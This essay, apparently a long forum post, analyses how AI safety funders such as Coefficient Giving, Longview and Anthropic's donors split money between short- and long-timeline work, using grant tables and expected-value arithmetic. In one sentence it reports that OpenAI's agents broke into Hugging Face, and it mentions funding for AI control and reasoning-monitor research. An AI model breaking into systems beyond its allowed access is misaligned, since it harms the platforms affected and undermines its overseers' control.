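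The foundation's staffing is a better clue. In 2025 Claire Zabel started the team that plans for an early arrival of transformative AI. According to her Coefficient Giving staff profile, *Claire Zabel*, the team also launches initiatives that would be especially helpful in that case. She ran the foundation's capacity-building team for catastrophic risks from 2018 to 2024. The other AI teams hedge across possible arrival dates. Without knowing the short-timelines team's budget, an outsider can't tell whether it directs 5% of the money or half.

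Four of the foundation's recent grants show what it is buying.

| Recipient | Amount | Period or condition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs | Alignment research |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million | Two years | Research on keeping untrustworthy AI under control |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | Three years | Tests and data on AI progress, and research on its economic effects |
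| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million | Initial grant | Drawing top mathematicians into AI safety |

Redwood's grant is about $35 million a year and should last until 2028. Epoch will receive about $23 million a year until 2029, more than two and a half times its yearly average from the foundation over the previous four years. A funder certain that transformative AI would arrive in 2027 would have little reason to promise Epoch a third year. But a funder who expected it in 2045 might also make two-year grants, because short grants let it check results before paying for more. The grant lengths are therefore evidence against extreme confidence in a very early date, but almost no evidence of what the foundation expects after 2029.

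The projects' purposes are more informative. Redwood studies dangers that today's models already show. Its chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that work was useful within weeks. Resolution plans to speed up its research with current AI, which also suits short timelines. Tsimerman's institute looks like the slowest of the four projects because the mathematicians first have to learn the subject. It received about 3% of the money in the table, but this was an initial grant, and a new institute can't spend as much as an established team.

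### From open calls to new organisations

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, described how the foundation finds projects. Its staff assess applications, renew and enlarge earlier grants, and look for people to found organisations that don't yet exist. As their timelines shortened, they put more effort into finding founders, because many gaps weren't attracting good applications. They had to close an open call for proposals to make time for this.

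The gaps Muehlhauser's team wants to fill include a credible scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, more outside auditors, better tools for monitoring AI models' written reasoning, and technology for verifying that countries keep international agreements on AI. An auditor could be useful within a year or two. Verification technology may not be useful until governments negotiate an agreement, although having it might make them more willing to negotiate one.

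Founding an organisation is a fairly slow response to short timelines. Suppose it takes six months to find a founder and another year to hire a team, while an existing group could start the same work in three months. If the yearly chance of AI arriving is constant and the median is four years away, the new organisation keeps 77% of its value and the existing group keeps 96%. The new organisation has to do about 24% more good to be the better choice, or about 7% more with a 12-year median. This difference matters little if the existing group has no interest in the work.

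Staff time is a bigger obstacle. Muehlhauser thought a new grantmaker could plausibly direct over $100 million in the first year. When the foundation hires one fewer grantmaker, the money that person would have directed usually goes unspent for another year. By September the foundation had shortened its investigations, and a typical grant needed approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It still named staff time as the main limit on its impact.

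This limit changes how the foundation should compare grants. Suppose a grantmaker can renew a $10 million grant in 100 hours, or spend 500 hours creating an organisation that then receives $5 million. The renewal distributes $100,000 per hour of the grantmaker's time, and the new organisation $10,000. If the money would otherwise go unspent, each dollar to the new organisation must do ten times as much good to justify the time. A funder following the gap-filling rule would miss this difference because the rule compares only dollars. The rule works best for a donor with more good projects than it can fund.

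One of Muehlhauser's readers doubted that skilled grantmakers were so scarce, and named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that could absorb another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder, hires temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. The reader asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same.

Muehlhauser replied that some groups want money from other funders to avoid depending on one. He said others could put more money to good use, but either fell short of the foundation's standard or were still waiting for a review. He also expected new staff to spend most of their time on strategy and on creating organisations, which takes much longer than judging applications. The shortage of grantmakers therefore seems worst for projects that don't exist yet. A smaller donor can still help quickly by funding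 groups that are waiting for a review.

People who want to start ambitious AI safety initiatives can also approach Coefficient Giving themselves through *Project Tailwind*, its public call for founders. This may reduce the time staff spend recruiting, but they will still have to judge the founders' plans.

### Funders with other leanings

A mid-2026 digest of AI safety funders estimated how much each gave in 2025 and would give in 2026. It put Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at about $400 million rather than $351 million because it counted a different set of grants.

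| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Broad, mostly through its own search for projects |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Advises large donors and runs its own funds |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Humanity's long-term survival, mostly by reducing risk from AI |
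| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research |

The 2026 figures are rough. Longview's figure is based on the assumption that Longview will move as much money in the second half of the year as in the first. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $130 million in grants, and the rest of its figure is the digest's guess. AISTOF, a fund that moves quickly to fill urgent gaps, had raised $30 million over three years but had not reported how much it had spent.

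Coefficient Giving's share of all the funding in the digest falls from about 70% in 2025 to about 55% in 2026, though some grants may appear twice. Its judgement about timelines therefore still affects more money than all the other funders' judgements combined. In October 2025 the foundation acknowledged that it held a concentrated share of the field's funding and asked other funders to correct its blind spots, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026).

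A funder's approach is only weak evidence of its timelines. Schmidt Sciences supports academic research, which often takes years, but academics can also study current models. AISTOF looks for urgent gaps, but a gap can be urgent for reasons unrelated to AI timelines, such as a promising student needing a scholarship by September. Tsimerman's institute got its grant within two weeks, but it may need years to change what mathematicians work on.

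The Survival and Flourishing Fund is just as hard to classify. Jaan Tallinn, who funds it, wants governments to certify data centres, limit the speed of AI development and require off-switches. These policies would help on a short timeline only if governments adopted them soon, but they could also protect people for decades. He also prioritises safety features built into AI hardware, which would take longer because manufacturers would have to design and sell new chips.

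Counting all of Schmidt Sciences' grants as long-timeline work and all of AISTOF's as short-timeline work would make little difference to the field as a whole, because the two funders together account for less than 2% of expected spending in 2026.

### What a tally could show

A donor trying to fill gaps needs to know how much others spend on short-timeline and long-timeline work, but published grants don't show the split clearly. Short-timeline work could make up anywhere from 23% to 99% of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion. This range assumes that the four Coefficient Giving grants in the earlier table all count towards the $1 billion, that Resolution and Redwood are short-timeline work, that Tsimerman's institute is long-timeline work, and that everything else could be either.

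A donor could narrow this range with Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants collected from public sources. The donor would choose a cut-off date, such as the end of 2031, and estimate how much of each grant's benefit would come before it. Two people should make these estimates separately, because they may disagree about general grants such as Epoch's. If one counts Epoch's $68 million entirely as short-timeline work and the other splits it evenly between short and long timelines, their short-timeline totals will differ by $34 million on Epoch alone.

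Public sources also leave out private grants, which may differ in kind from public ones. For example, funders might not disclose politically sensitive work, much of which would be for short timelines. A tally would still be better than the invented $300 million and $900 million in the earlier examples, provided the donor treats it as a range.

A funder's exact budget split would not be enough to infer when it expects transformative AI. With no other funders, one following the gap-filling rule would spend 60% on short-timeline work if it saw a 60% chance of AI arriving early. It would spend the same share if it saw only a 43% chance but thought success was worth twice as much if AI came early. A shortage of grantmakers, or of good projects on one side, could also produce a 60% share.

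### Whether funders neglect slow work

Ord suspects that specialists have gone beyond hedging against early AI and are now betting on it. He sees many more appeals for work aimed at very short timelines than for work aimed at long ones, but admits that the full portfolio is hard to know. He thinks specialists probably undervalue projects that need five or more years to produce results.

Ord's experience shows why such projects can be valuable. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members, and Ord estimates that they have done thousands of times as much good as he would have done alone. A three-year evaluation would have missed most of this. But the example is unusually favourable, because people rarely cite movements that stayed small.

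Coefficient Giving thinks most of its AI work is worth doing even if timelines are long. It also says it wants to make progress on neglected priorities that take a lot of time. Ord could still be right, because work can be worth doing on a long timeline without being the best preparation for one.

Suppose a project to test current models does 10 units of good if AI comes early and 3 if it comes late, while a new university institute does none if AI comes early and 8 if it comes late. With a 40% chance of early arrival, the testing project has an expected value of 5.8 and the institute 4.8, so the first grant should go to testing. A funder could keep choosing testing projects and truthfully say that all of them help on long timelines. But as good testing projects run out, the next one might do only half as much good. Its expected value would be 2.9, making the institute the better choice.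 To answer Ord, a funder would have to show that it notices when the next testing project is worth less than the institute.

In an interview with Wiblin, Ord argued for a balanced portfolio of short-timeline and long-timeline work. He agreed that short-timeline work has special advantages, including being more concrete and more neglected.

Several funders have reportedly refused to support human intelligence enhancement, a slow project, saying in effect that AGI is coming too soon for it to matter. This account comes from an advocate of reprogenetics, which would use reproductive and genetic technology to help parents have more intelligent children. The advocate says the work is short of money and considers greater human intelligence one of the few robust ways to escape the danger from AI.

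The advocate guesses that such funders might mean a 90% chance of AGI within 20 years, and replies that the difference between 90% and 40% matters a great deal. If the project needs 20 years to pay off, it keeps 10% of its value at a 90% chance and 60%, six times as much, at a 40% chance. The project might need 25 years, because researchers have to develop the technology before the children can grow up. It would keep about 10% of its value on Kokotajlo's March forecast, and between a quarter and a third on a curve fitted to Ord's.

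A project that keeps 10% of its value can still be worth funding if its full value per dollar is more than ten times that of the alternatives. A funder therefore needs to estimate the project's benefits as well as when AGI will arrive. The benefits of making people more intelligent are very uncertain. One critic pointed out that more intelligent people might build AGI faster, or might still fail to make it safe. The critic also argued that the leaders of AI companies are already very intelligent but reason badly about the danger.

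The advocate answered that making AGI safe probably requires more brainpower than building it, because safety researchers get much poorer feedback on whether they are succeeding. If that is right, more intelligent researchers would help safety more than they helped AI development. Another commenter partly agreed but noted that a problem requiring exceptional intelligence isn't always harder for society to solve. Shannon's work on information theory may have required rarer intelligence than the steam engine, but the steam engine took more people and labour.

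Funders could reject the project over these doubts even if they expected AGI in 2060. The account also gives only the advocate's side of the conversations. It is some evidence that funders now use short timelines as a quick reason to refuse slow projects, but it doesn't show how often this happens or whether the refusals were mistakes.

### Looking back at ten years of growth

The past decade can help us judge whether the field invested enough in slow growth. In a 2026 poll on Ord's paper for the Global Priorities Project, the EA Forum asked readers whether people should have focused more on building funding, power, general expertise and a larger, more cohesive community.

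One reader thought the decade had been a marked success but that the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems. The same reader thought people had several times drained energy and money from projects that were producing growth. Another wished the movement had invested in recruitment like the School for Moral Ambition's, which encourages people to choose meaningful careers over highly paid ones. A third based their vote on the view that people with short AI timelines have too much influence on the discussion.

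These replies are weak evidence about AI safety budgets because the question covered effective altruism as a whole, and people who read a movement's forum probably tend to want the movement to grow.

Farquhar put AI safety spending at $6.6 million in 2016, and the funders in the mid-2026 digest gave roughly $550 million in 2025. The two totals don't count exactly the same things, but they imply average growth of about 64% a year. Experienced people are still scarce. MATS found too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers, and Muehlhauser's team is similarly short of experienced grantmakers. It can hire some people straight from university, but only as many as its experienced managers can take on.

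That pattern suggests the field needed to invest more, earlier, in people who could later manage others. More money in 2026 can't produce a manager with ten years of AI safety experience if nobody trained that person in 2016. Growth also looks safer in hindsight than it was. If transformative AI had arrived in 2020, the people who spent the previous four years recruiting would have achieved little.

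### The new Anthropic money

The next large test of funders' priorities will come from Anthropic. At the share price on 23 November, its charitable fund held about $74 billion, and employees' pledged shares and the company's matching gifts came to about $70 billion. Canelakes reports that about half the staff take part in the donation programme. The company matches donated shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer employees.

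Almost none of this money has reached charities. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to the Associated Press. The limits last 180 days for most holders and 365 for the founders, but could end sooner, after the company reports its results. Employees may also put shares into donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for giving the money to charities. If Lifland and colleagues are right that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, much of the money will come too late to pay for preparation.

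Anthropic itself has already made smaller commitments, including $200 million for research and other work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that helps charities use AI, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. It has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Only the Public First Action money, about 9% of the four sums combined, is clearly for AI safety. But the company chose these recipients, several of them before the share sale, so its choices are weak evidence of what employees will support.

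The founders' choices are also unclear. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the share sale that at least one of them would soon donate to a government savings programme for children. Their pledges were worth an estimated $37.8 billion in March, according to Transformer, and $112 billion at the November offer price. The value nearly tripled in eight months, which is a good reason not to build a budget around one estimate.

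The $40 billion a year that Stan reported for the whole sector is just as provisional. It is a projection from a model, and it covers every cause. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, gave the figure and compares it to the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks AI donors may give with unusual urgency, but says few technology executives have ever managed to give away most of their wealth.

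Transformer expected AI safety groups whose work fits Anthropic's approach to benefit most, including evaluators and alignment researchers. It thought groups that want to halt AI development, such as PauseAI, were unlikely to receive much. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the publication has a connection to the field it was describing. Some evaluators would have to refuse the money. METR accepts nothing from AI companies or their executives, and says its rules are usually stricter in practice.

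If this forecast is right, the new money will mostly support technical work that can help soon. One advocate of political campaigning argues that charitable research groups already have plenty of money while lobbying groups are short of it. A donor who agrees could fund lobbying now as short-timeline work, because total funding for that category can be large even when some groups within it are short of money.

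The new donors' own timelines may matter even more. Muehlhauser wrote in May that many employees of leading AI companies increasingly expected AI to take over all AI research within a year or two. Employees who believe this have little reason to pay for doctorates or new academic fields. Giving 1% of the $144 billion to AI safety would add about $1.4 billion, more than Coefficient Giving would commit in 2026 if its total stayed close to $1 billion, but slow projects could still be short of money.
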